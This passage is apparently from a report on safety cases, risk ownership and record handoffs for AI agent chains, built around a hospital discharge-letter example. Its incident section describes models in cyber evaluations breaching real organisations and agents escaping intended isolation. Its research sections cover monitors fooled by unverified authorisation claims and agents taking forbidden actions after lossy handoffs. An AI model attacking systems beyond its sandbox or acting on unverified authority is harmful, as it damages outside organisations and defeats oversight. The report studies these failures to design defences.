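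The day after the Haddon-Cave report was published, the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly. Its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) did not address the finding of deliberate non-disclosure. The company also maintained that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. Two weeks later, its chairman answered a question about the crash by pointing out that the inquiry had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009).

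QinetiQ first asked for time to study the findings. GovCon Wire (2010) reported that the company then had Sir Robert Nelson review the criticisms independently and, on his recommendation, created the post of Group Safety Director. The Ministry of Defence apologised for the mistakes on behalf of itself and the Royal Air Force. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new structure of Duty Holders, the people who answer for the safety of equipment in use.

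Haddon-Cave also wanted the armed forces to stop contracting out their safety cases and to give front-line crews and engineers a major part in writing them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" because the old name encouraged people to assume safety. He warned that outsourcing can make it unclear where a risk lies, and that a customer has to keep enough expertise to question what it buys. A hospital that rents an agent and asks the supplier to write the agent's entire safety case runs the same risks.

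### What a signature means

Everyone who signed off the Nimrod's safety case could later have claimed to have meant something different by it. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), its current procedure, separates three meanings:

- To *agree* a report is to confirm that it fairly represents the current situation, as far as the signatory knows.
- To *endorse* it is to confirm that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice.
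- To *authorise* it is to allow its issue and to accept responsibility.

Only authorising involves taking on the risk. An expert who agrees a report has vouched for its accuracy within her own field, and an auditor who endorses it may have checked only the procedure. These definitions predate the inquiry's report and appear in the Ministry of Defence's *SMP12* (2007), which also sets out the chain of signatures role by role. In that chain, one independent reviewer checks whether the team followed the process and another checks whether the results are reasonable. Not every project needs both, but a team that has only the process review should not cite it as support for the results.

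Under the current procedure, the project remains responsible for safety even when it follows an adviser's recommendation or complies with a regulator, though doing so is evidence of good practice. It also remains responsible when a contractor writes and maintains the safety case. If the responsible person rejects a specialist's advice, they have to justify the decision in writing.

For land equipment, the Duty Holder and the project's safety lead both sign the relevant part of the safety case, and sign again whenever a new issue of the safety case comes out. This is close to the agreement condition, because the person who will operate the equipment has to sign the argument. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, likewise makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing risks.

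Sometimes a project has to go ahead with gaps in its evidence. The ministry calls the resulting restrictions *caveats* and wants the responsible person to consider how to tell everyone who needs to know, how to enforce them, whether they create new hazards, and whether they could interact. The hospital has two. Its clinicians must read the medicines as if the checker had not run, and must confirm the allergies with the patient. Each is reasonable alone, but clinicians have to do both in the same few minutes, so one who phones the patient may skim the medicines.

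In the Ministry of Defence, a risk that remains unacceptable after every practicable measure goes up to two-star level, the rank of a major general. If the senior officers and the Duty Holder decide to take it anyway, they must record in writing the circumstances in which the exposure is acceptable, and why. The ministry's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* adds that a contract should define where the ministry's safety work meets the contractor's, so the two sides can agree who accepts which risks before anything goes wrong.

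Someone still has to enforce these rules. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ's sign-off broke regulations and standards that already applied. The hospital could still use the definitions at almost no cost, by replacing a single "Approve" button with separate ones for "I have checked this part" and "I accept the remaining risk".

### Who hands what to whom in other sectors

Five sets of rules outside British defence differ in how they name an owner for a risk and get it accepted. DCB0129 and DCB0160 are a pair of NHS standards for health software in England, the first for manufacturers and the second for the organisations that use their products. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. EN 50129 covers railway signalling, ISO 26262 covers electronics in road vehicles, and MIL-STD-882E is the US military's standard for system safety.

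| Rule | What one party hands over | What the receiver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The manufacturer gives the hospital a clinical safety case report | Write a safety case of its own, for its own wards and staff |
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer informs users of significant residual risks | Nothing under this standard, which binds only the manufacturer |
| EN 50129 | The supplier lists the conditions on which its safety case depends | Meet each condition, or carry it forward into its own safety case |
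| ISO 26262 | The maker of a component lists what it assumed about the car | Compare each assumption with the real car and resolve any mismatch |
| MIL-STD-882E | Engineers give a risk assessment to an official | Accept the risk or refuse it, at a rank that rises with the risk |

Under the NHS standards, each side must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, so somebody on the receiving side is able to understand a clinical hazard. The hospital's separate safety case matters because the manufacturer cannot know how a particular ward works. The manufacturer may have shown that its software displays allergies correctly, while the hospital's staff read letters on a screen that cuts off the last line. A hospital that builds its own software, such as the checker in the example, also takes on the manufacturer's duties.

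NHS England has applied the same division to AI. Its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which turn a spoken consultation into written notes, expects suppliers to meet DCB0129 and the organisations that adopt the tools to meet DCB0160, so a supplier's compliance does not replace the adopting organisation's own.

ISO 14971 is a weaker way to transfer risk. The manufacturer decides whether the overall residual risk is acceptable, then discloses the significant risks in the device's accompanying documents. Guidance on the standard separates this disclosure from *information for safety*, which tells the user how to avoid harm. "The comparison misses about one wrong medicine list in five" is disclosure, and "Read the medicines yourself" is information for safety. Users need both, because they can easily ignore an instruction given without a reason, and a statistic alone doesn't tell them what to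 do. But a user who reads the documents has not thereby agreed to take on the risk, so the manufacturer still owns it.

Railway engineers call the conditions in a supplier's safety case *safety-related application conditions*. Their rule is the most useful of the five for a chain of agents because it requires whoever receives a condition to either meet it or pass it on. Suppose the supplier of the extracting agent limits its claims to typed charts. The hospital must either keep handwritten charts away from the agent or pass the condition on by telling the next party that letters based on handwritten charts lack this assurance. However, the rule does not ensure that the last party in the chain can comply, and a supplier could push difficult work downstream by calling it a condition.

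Carmakers face a different difficulty, because a supplier may design a component before it knows which car will contain it. ISO 26262 calls this a *safety element out of context*. The supplier has to assume, for example, that another part of the car will cut the power within a certain time if the component fails. No buyer has agreed to that assumption when the supplier records it, so the carmaker has to check it later. If it is wrong, someone has to change the component, change the car, or show that the difference does not affect safety. Developers of most AI models likewise write down their assumptions long before a user, such as a hospital, considers the model.

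MIL-STD-882E has the clearest rules on who may accept a risk. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a matrix combines the ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. A hazard that could kill rates at least medium, however improbable it is, unless the engineers eliminate it. Under the US defence department's acquisition policy, a program manager may accept low and medium risks, while serious risks need acceptance from a program executive officer and high risks from the service's head of acquisition. A representative of the equipment's users must formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

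The hospital cannot place its allergy item in such a matrix because nobody has counted the errors. The cautious course is to treat any unmeasured risk that could kill someone as high until someone has measured it. Otherwise a manager could keep the authority to accept a risk himself by never measuring it.

Frameworks for AI agents are less exact about who accepts which risks. Khoo and colleagues want organisations to add measures until the residual risk is acceptable, and they assign a central governance team to audit what developers declare. They also let an organisation set thresholds of likelihood and impact, below which a risk needs no explicit treatment. In their example of a research agent, 38 risks apply to the system and only 10 exceed the thresholds. The organisation has in effect accepted the other 28 by setting the thresholds where it did. That may be sensible, since nobody can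 treat every risk, but whoever sets the thresholds should sign to accept the risks that fall below them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts similar duties into law for *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit decisions and emergency medical triage. It distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it at work.

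Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also consider how much knowledge and experience it can expect the deployer to have. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so two providers could judge the same error rate differently.

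Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that include the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures that let people oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A rota that gives an untrained doctor a dozen letters and no power to stop them would not meet that standard. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

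These articles deal well with informing the receiver and with the receiver's ability to act, but agreement has a smaller role. The deployer's duties apply by law whether or not anyone at the hospital has accepted them, and the only practical way for the hospital to refuse them is not to use the system. Article 25 does require the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Many free and open-source components are exempt, although the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

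Article 25 can also turn a deployer into a provider. Suppose a hospital buys a general writing assistant and starts using it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. It has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so it takes on the provider's duties, including judging the residual risk. The original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn the system into a high-risk one. If it did, the hospital would own the whole risk without the documents it needs to assess it, which is a good reason to check for such a clause before changing a system's purpose.

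Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Whether a tool for discharge letters would count as high-risk depends on its purpose and on how those other laws class it.

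### AI tests that reached real organisations

To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, developers give it practice targets in a closed environment. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach anything else, an assumption that proved false at two leading companies in 2026.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some from as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Calling the evaluations misconfigured puts the fault in how people set them up, and whoever started them was relying on a boundary that was not in place.

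The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents earlier in July also began in a cyber evaluation. METR's investigation described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, and until then Hugging Face, which bore the harm, knew more about the attack than OpenAI, which ran the test.

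Both developers took responsibility for the incidents as companies. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. A pause stops further harm, but a particular person still needs to confirm the isolation before the next evaluation starts.

That confirmation is easily missed when several teams share the work. One may supply the model, another build the practice targets and a third run the network, and each can reasonably assume that another has tested the boundary. A residual record for the item would include the claim ("the model can reach only the practice targets"), the evidence for it on the day of the run, and the name of the person with the authority to stop the test. If an outside evaluator runs the environment, the developer should get the evaluator's explicit agreement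 to own the item, and should remain its owner until then. Organisations outside the boundary cannot accept any of this risk, because nobody has told them about the test.

### Owners for the hospital's two items

MED-1, the record of medicine errors that get past the checker, lists P. Lowe, who manages the program, as its owner. Lowe can repeat the test, correct the comparison rules and withdraw the checker if the error rate rises. He should accept only if he is given a pharmacist's time to judge the test letters. The medical director, who answers for patients' care across the hospital, should decide whether 10 wrong letters in 922 are acceptable, because Lowe has an interest in keeping his program in use.

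The named owner of ALL-1, the allergy record, is J. Marsh, the chief pharmacist. She has promised to check 300 letters with patients between 14 September and 30 November. At ten minutes a call, that is 50 hours over 11 weeks, or about four and a half hours a week. If her department cannot spare that time, she should refuse the item or ask for more staff now, rather than miss the November date.

She also lacks the authority to instruct the doctors to confirm allergies before they sign, which the item requires. The medical director has that authority, so he has to either issue the instruction and find the clinicians' 77 hours, or allow letters to go out with "allergies not confirmed" printed beside the list. If the letters carried that note, the hospital would still be responsible for the item.

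The medical director's acceptance of ALL-1 could read as follows:

> I have read ALL-1, version 1. No program compares allergies, and nobody knows how many letters list them wrongly. An error could kill a patient. I accept this risk for adult-ward letters until 14 December 2026, provided clinicians confirm allergies with the patient before signing. J. Marsh has agreed to own this item. I will withdraw this permission if her check finds more than one error in 300 letters, or if any patient is harmed.

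The limit of one error is his to choose, and he should choose it before the calls begin. Even one error in 300 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so he may prefer to stop at the first error.

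## Carrying records through agent handoffs

The medical director accepted the allergy risk on condition that clinicians ask patients about allergies before they sign. A clinician who never sees ALL-1 may not know to ask. In the hospital's chain, a memory step condenses the checker's notes before they reach her, and she cannot tell what it leaves out.

A handoff can corrupt a claim's verification status in two ways. The status can be lost while the claim remains, as when "penicillin allergy, not confirmed" becomes "penicillin allergy". The system can also give a claim more credence merely because it passed through a trusted component. If the drafting agent asks another language model whether an allergy list is complete, and the software stores the answer "yes" with data from the prescribing record, later layers will treat the model's guess as fact.

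### How claims lose the label "unverified"

Hu calls the loss of a status *verification-status laundering* and measures its effect on monitors. A monitor is a check in which a language model reads a proposed action and notes from earlier agents, then approves or refuses the action. The study used 40 risky requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data, and 16 safe, routine ones, such as restarting a test server. The risky requests were acceptable only if someone had actually authorised them.

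Each request came with a note. The note either contained nothing about authorisation or claimed that the action was authorised, and the study marked that claim as unverified, left it unmarked, or marked it as verified. Nine of the eleven monitors were open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two were hosted models that users reach over the internet. Six of the monitors approved risky requests at these rates:

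| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Claim with no mark | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (hosted) | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini (hosted) | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

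For the open-weight models, the rate is the average probability the model assigned to approving, and for the hosted models, it is the share of sampled answers that were approvals.

Five of the eleven monitors, including the first four in the table, approved requests much less often when the claim was marked "unverified". Without the mark, they approved about as often as if someone had verified the claim. Most of the others approved almost as often with the mark as without it. Qwen2.5-3B went from approving 4% of risky requests to 99% when the note added an explicitly unverified claim, so preserving the mark would not help a system that relied on that model.

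Ordinary agents lose the mark even when nobody is attacking the system. Hu had five models summarise notes marked unverified and five condense such notes for storage in memory. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then judged the results without being told which model had written them. The summarisers lost the unverified status completely in 10% to 13% of outputs, most of them from the smallest model. The memory compressors lost it in 36% to 90% of notes, depending on the model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, also identifies memory condensing as a point where a finding can lose its hedges.

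The study put a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor in sequence to test how these losses affect decisions. Three monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky requests when they saw the original mark, and 57% to 81% after the notes had passed through the summariser and the memory compressor.

### Why keeping the words was not enough

A more faithful summariser can keep a caveat without keeping its link to the claim it qualifies. When Hu replaced the small model in the chain with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of notes that kept some wording about the status rose from 59% to 98%. Two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests, compared with 0% to 4% when they saw the original mark. In typical notes, the authorisation had become the main statement and the caveat had moved to the end, with nothing to show what it qualified. A clinician would have the same trouble with a note that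 lists a penicillin allergy, reports that the medicines match, and ends with "verification not available", because she could not tell which statement the ending refers to.

When notes had lost their status mark, adding it back at the end only partly restored the monitors' caution. On the 15 such notes per monitor, approval fell by 15 to 27 percentage points but stayed far above its original level. Putting the mark right next to the claim seemed to work better, but the evidence is weak because only four of those notes still contained the claim.

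In the same chain, monitors that saw the intact mark also refused 47% to 100% of the safe requests, while after the summariser and the memory compressor they refused none. The mark made monitors more likely to refuse any request, but no better at telling risky requests from safe ones. Counting only approvals of risky requests would hide this, because a monitor that refuses everything scores perfectly on that measure.

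Another remedy, instructing the monitor that only verified authorisation counts, had mixed results in six models. The instruction removed the effect of a lost mark in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also made Llama-3.1-8B much more likely to refuse safe requests, even when their authorisation was verified. A team relying on such an instruction therefore has to test it on its own monitor, with both safe and risky requests.

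The study has several limits. The monitors were small or lightweight models, and a stronger one might notice that an unexplained authorisation proves nothing. Hu wrote the 56 requests, and the full chain changed the length and tone of the notes as well as their status. Two sets of requests by other researchers provided a partial check. Adding an unsupported claim of authorisation to harmful or unsafe requests raised average approval from 16% to 30% on one set and from 53% to 74% on the other. This comparison shows the effect of adding a claim but isolates the effect of losing the mark less cleanly. The study recommends carrying the status separately from the text, but did not build or test a complete system that does so.

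### Requirements that turn into suggestions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied a similar loss in newer and mostly larger models. In their office tasks, a reviewing agent finds an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval, and the action must not go ahead until someone resolves it. Another step writes the handoff, and a final agent sees it but not the full policy. The researchers analysed 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had found the condition.

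When the final agent received the reviewer's finding directly, it never took a forbidden action. Results were much worse when the handoff was rewritten. The most harmful kind of rewrite left the missing approval to a later agent without naming who had to obtain it. In 76.7% of those handoffs the condition was no longer binding, and in 60.8% of runs the final agent chose the forbidden action. The agent often mentioned the missing approval and went ahead anyway. At the hospital, the instruction to confirm allergies before signing could similarly become a remark that somebody may want to look at them.

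Results varied widely between models. Across all the kinds of handoff, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning lost the condition in 2.9% of runs and never took a forbidden action. DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning lost it in 64.8% of runs and took the forbidden action in 58.3%. The two models ran on different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. Sun and colleagues created the pressures deliberately, for example by stressing a deadline or repeating that the risk was low. The results therefore show how handoffs can fail, but they don't measure how often handoffs fail in ordinary use.

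Some doubts are lost before anyone writes the handoff. Suppose the extracting agent cannot tell whether a handwritten dose is 5 mg or 50 mg and slightly favours 5 mg. The form has one field for the dose, so the agent enters "5 mg", just as it would if it were certain. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that most connections between agents carry the decision but leave out how close it was. In their tests, every model that received another agent's work was less overconfident when the work came with a signal of uncertainty.

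Shi and colleagues would pass along part of the first model's internal state, which holds more detail than a single score. That might help the next model, but a clinician would still need words such as "dose unclear, 5 or 50 mg".

### Claims that gain standing from a tool

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, analyse the second kind of corruption. They start from the *warrant* of a claim, meaning the chain of observations and accepted rules that justifies it. *Semantic laundering* happens when four things are true:

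1. A claim has weak warrant.
2. It passes through a boundary, such as a call to a tool.
3. The system treats what comes out as having strong warrant.
4. No new observation and no validated rule entered along the way.

Many agent frameworks make this easy because they add the result of every tool call to the agent's working text in the same form. Romanchuk and Bondar want developers to sort tools into three classes instead:

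| Class | What the tool does | Hospital example | Can its result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reads the state of the world | A query to the prescribing record | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by fixed rules | A program that adds up a patient's daily dose | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new statements | A language model that judges whether a letter looks complete | No |

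They also offer a proof that agents will end up justifying their own claims if the system treats agents' statements and tool results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements written by models affect how much trust a claim receives. Suppose an agent claims that a letter is safe to send and calls a second model, packaged as a tool, to assess the claim. If the second model agrees, the system records the agreement as an observation and raises the claim's status, although nobody has looked at anything except the claim.

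Labelling the tool as a generator would break the circle, because its results could no longer count as observations, but a better second model would not help, because it would still produce a statement. Romanchuk and Bondar present this as a logical result and did not run experiments. They believe the three assumptions describe the dominant design of agent frameworks, but do not claim that every system has to satisfy them.

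### When a second model's approval is evidence

The argument works well for a judge that sees only the claim and whose accuracy nobody has measured. Romanchuk and Bondar go too far when they conclude that model judges are structurally unsound whenever the system does not separate the types of statement. A judge that opens the patient's chart adds information that was not in the letter, even if it sometimes misreads the chart. A judge with error rates measured against known answers can provide evidence even though it is sometimes wrong, as a laboratory test can.

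Suppose the hospital, where 5% of letters contain a medicine error, tries two model judges. One is given only the letter and approves 95% of the correct letters and 90% of the wrong ones. Among the letters it approves, 4.7% are still wrong, so its approval barely lowers the chance of an error. The other compares the letter with the chart and performs as well as the hospital's checker, which leaves errors in 1.1%. Both return the word "approved", so the status has to include what the judge was given and how often it misses mistakes by this particular drafting agent, since a writer and a judge often miss the same ones.

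Sorting tools into classes does not solve everything either. A database query is an observation of what the database contains, but if a model wrote the entry, the query returns the model's statement. The hospital's memory step could turn a guess into an apparent observation just by saving it and reading it back. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes that a memory for agents should keep four questions apart:

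- Is the entry in the current official version of the memory?
- Did the named author really write it?
- Does the linked evidence meet the system's rules for using the entry?
- Is the entry an observation, a report of what someone else claimed, or a hypothesis?

An allergy entry in the memory may carry the extracting agent's genuine signature even though its only support is a badly scanned page. Repetition can also mislead, since three notes copied from that page are still one piece of evidence. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests whether agents can tell repeated evidence from independent evidence. It includes groups of articles that all cite one document and groups that cite independent documents for the same claim, with surface features matched so that only the sources differ.

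### Keeping the status outside the text

The most promising repair is to store the status in separate fields attached to the claim, and to have ordinary software copy those fields so that no model rewrites them. At the hospital, this would take four steps:

1. The checker saves its record in a database and attaches the record's identifier to the claim.
2. The memory step's model receives the free text to condense, but has no access to the records.
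3. Software attaches the identifiers of all open items to the condensed note.
4. The clinician's screen fetches each record and shows it beside the part of the letter it concerns.

Putting a record's status in a labelled field within the text does not ensure that a summariser will keep it. Hu passed the same status to two summarisers, either in ordinary sentences or as a labelled field in JSON, a common format for structured data. Qwen2.5-7B kept the status in 85% to 88% of its summaries when it came as a field and in only 20% to 25% when it came as sentences. Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse, keeping the status in 10% of its summaries when it came as a field and in all of them when it came as sentences. A team that tested only one of these models would have been wrong to assume that the other behaved the same way.

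Sun and colleagues found that models usually follow a status when the handoff preserves it. They took 64 handoffs, most of which no longer conveyed that an unmet condition forbade the action, and added four fields: the instruction to stop, the condition still to be met, the person who can resolve it, and a safe alternative. The share of runs in which the final agent recognised the condition as binding rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

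The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test, adding only that instruction cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them only to 73.4%. A record for the clinician should therefore begin with "Do not sign until you have asked about allergies", followed by the fact that nobody has checked them. The researchers took the restored fields from the original task, but a working system can restore a record only if it has kept a copy.

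That copy also needs protection from changes. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory in which each entry has a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone alters the entry. The signed record includes who wrote the entry, which earlier entries it came from, and one of four trust levels, which separate trusted entries from outside material and from entries derived from either. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the entry since its author wrote it, but the entry can still be wrong.

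Links to earlier entries are especially useful when a model merges claims. Suppose the memory step combines "takes warfarin", which the checker has compared with the record, and "no known allergies", which nobody has checked, into "takes warfarin and has no known allergies". Neither original status fits the new sentence. The safest rule is to treat it as a new claim, link it to both original claims, and give it the weaker status until somebody checks it.

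### Memory that keeps a path to its sources

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, point out that a summariser has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what a later reader will ask. In their example, which is close to the hospital's, a system condenses "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", and somebody later asks whether a snack is safe. They tested four existing memory systems that store summaries, using LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The systems answered between 14.7% and 23.3% of the questions wrongly because the summaries lacked evidence that the full conversations contained.

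The TierMem system keeps the full conversation in a log that nobody can change and links every summary to the pages it came from. A small model called a router decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question or the system has to open the log.

| What the system reads | Correct answers on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% |
| Summaries, and the log when the router asks for it | 85.1% |
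| The log for every question | 87.3% |

TierMem processed 54% less text than a system that always read the log. Its accuracy fell to 83.6% without the links from summaries to pages, so the links made a small but useful difference. They helped most on questions for which the system opened the log, raising accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%.

The router is also a check that misses some cases. It opened the log for 71.7% of the questions that needed it, and for the rest the system relied on a summary that lacked the decisive detail. The hospital could avoid this for allergies with a fixed rule that the software always opens the chart for allergy questions, regardless of the router's output.

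*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design called MEMIR. This memory stores word-for-word evidence, search aids such as names and dates, and factual claims as separate types. Every claim must link to a passage that supports it, and only claims can enter an answer as facts. If the memory holds too little evidence, the answering model is instructed to report that instead of guessing.

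On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR scored an average of 48.3 out of 100, and the best of five rival systems scored 40.7. On questions that a system should decline to answer, MEMIR scored 37.5 and the best rival 25.0, so MEMIR still answers many questions it should decline. On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, it scored below several rivals on one of the three measures.

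These results support keeping a path back to the source, but neither benchmark tests whether a label such as "unverified" survives a handoff. A link also does not guarantee that the model interpreted the linked passage correctly. If the chart contains "mother allergic to penicillin" and the extracting agent records an allergy for the patient, the claim is false even though it links to the chart. If the clinician has a reason to check the claim, she can find the mistake quickly by following the link.

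### A gate that refuses incomplete work

A layer can protect itself by refusing any work that arrives without its record. A fixed program should decide what to refuse, because a model that reads the record might be persuaded to overlook a gap. The hospital's gate, which holds back letters whose records have no owner or have expired, could also check that the allergy record is attached and belongs to this version of the letter.

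*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tests a gate for lists of requirements that one agent extracts from a request and passes to another. The gate signs only lists that meet a fixed set of criteria. In development, it signed all 12 correct lists and refused 14 of 24 lists that models had extracted. When the researchers removed or altered a requirement in a correct list, the gate refused the list. In the main test, the number of refusals depended heavily on which model wrote the lists. In one condition, the gate refused 4 lists from one model and 22 from another.

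In development, the gate stopped more than half of the lists that models extracted, so a team that installs one needs a plan for what it stops. Those tests covered only six requests, and a count of refusals does not show how many were justified. If the hospital's memory step lost the record for 10% of the 922 letters that passed the checker, the gate would hold back 92 letters. At five minutes each, restoring the records would take nearly eight hours. The hospital would do better to repair the memory step than to hire someone to restore lost records. It should also avoid letting staff switch the gate off on busy days.

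A gate can also hold a transfer until the receiver agrees to it. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a person ending a shift proposes a handoff that lists each task's status, next action, blockers and applicable rules. The system reassigns the tasks only after the next person accepts. Their acceptance proves that they agreed to the handoff, but not that they read the list. An agent with weak or conflicting evidence can also decline to answer, which sends the question to a suitable person.

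### Checking that the records survived

A gate can see that a record is present, but an intact-looking record may have changed on the way. After each handoff, a program should therefore compare the record that left with the record that arrived. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines a measure for this, the *Provenance Preservation Rate*. An agent's output counts as complete only if it passes five tests:

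- It is valid JSON and contains the text of the claim.
- Its status matches the status that the agent received.
- It names the same source.
- It includes the same evidence.
- Its list of earlier stages and its count of handoffs are correct.

Each stage's rate is the share of its outputs that pass all five tests. If the memory step erases "not confirmed", the next layer can copy the damaged record perfectly and score 100%, so anyone who reads only the latest figure would miss the error. The hospital should also compare the last record in the chain with the first, and accept a difference only if somebody recorded a reason for it, such as a phone call that confirmed the allergy.

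A fixed program is better for these comparisons than a small model. When Hu asked GPT-4o-mini which summaries had lost their status, it flagged 75% of them, about six times the share for the two stronger models. Qwen2.5-7B made the opposite mistake with the memory notes, flagging none of them.

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) gives an example from a memory system that developers were turning into a product. One step merged similar lessons and rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields, silently dropping all others, including the number of cases that supported the lesson and a label that another team relied on. The developers now compare the total number of supporting cases before and after each merge, and an automatic test enforces that none are lost. If the model leaves a lesson out of the merge, the software carries it over word for word. Their general rule is that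 every stage must preserve any field that a later stage uses.

Looking only at final decisions would miss many such losses. Sun and colleagues prompted the final agent to check for authorisation but left the damaged handoffs unchanged. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs still failed to convey the condition properly. The next agent to reuse the same note would not have the protection of that prompt. Likewise, if the hospital audited only the signed letters, it might never learn that the memory step was dropping ALL-1, because careful clinicians had asked about allergies out of habit.

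Small losses at each handoff add up over a chain. The hospital's six layers have five handoffs, and a doubt that the extracting agent records has to survive all five to reach the family doctor. If each handoff preserves a record 90% of the time, independently of the others, the record has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of reaching the doctor. For 90% of records to reach the doctor, each handoff would have to preserve about 98%.

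Losses at successive handoffs may not be independent, just as the misses of successive checks may not be. Suppose each of five handoffs loses a tenth of the original records. If they all lose the same tenth, perhaps the records with unusually long text, 90% survive, but only 50% survive if each loses a different tenth. The hospital can find out which records are lost at each handoff only by following individual records from start to finish.

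Some handoffs will probably lose more records than others. Suppose four of the five keep 98% of the records and the memory step keeps 40%, the middle result among the memory compressors in Hu's audit. Then 37% of the records survive the whole chain. Making the other four handoffs perfect would raise this only to 40%, while raising the memory step to 98% would bring it to 90%. A check that finds and restores lost records also helps a great deal. In the chain where each handoff keeps 90%, if the check restored nine out of ten lost records, each handoff would in effect keep 99%, and 95% of the records would survive all five.

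Such comparisons will be harder between organisations, because they first have to agree on the fields. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents did, reports that these traces still have no common format, although older standards for recording where data came from supply some of the parts. The hospital and the supplier of its extracting agent would have to agree on a format in their contract.

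Removing a handoff can be simpler than repairing it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, examined a system in which a coordinating agent gives coding work to other agents. The coordinator did not always pass on what they needed, including the format of incoming files. When one agent both read the file describing the format and wrote the code, the three models tested that way never failed to read the attachments. The hospital's four-step design also removes a handoff, because the memory step never handles the records.

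## Keeping the record current and auditing it

A record can reach the clinician word for word and still mislead her, because the system may have changed since somebody wrote it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate earlier evidence about an AI system, including retraining, refreshed data, new tools and changes to the scaffolding (the ordinary software around a model). At the hospital, five kinds of change matter most:

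| Change | Example | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the drafting agent | The 1.1% in MED-1 describes letters the hospital no longer produces |
| Changed tool | The prescribing software starts storing doses in micrograms instead of milligrams | The checker's miss rate and false-alarm rate may both be wrong |
| New user group | The children's ward starts using the system | Neither record covers that ward |
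| Moved threshold | The medical director lowers the limit for medicine errors from 2% to 1% | The test no longer supports the claim in MED-1 |
| Failed assumption | A ward starts updating its prescribing record only once a day | A letter can match the record when both are out of date |

A change to the limit is easy to overlook because nothing in the software changes. The test's upper bound of 1.8% meets a limit of 2% but not 1%.

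### Expiry, reopening and discharge

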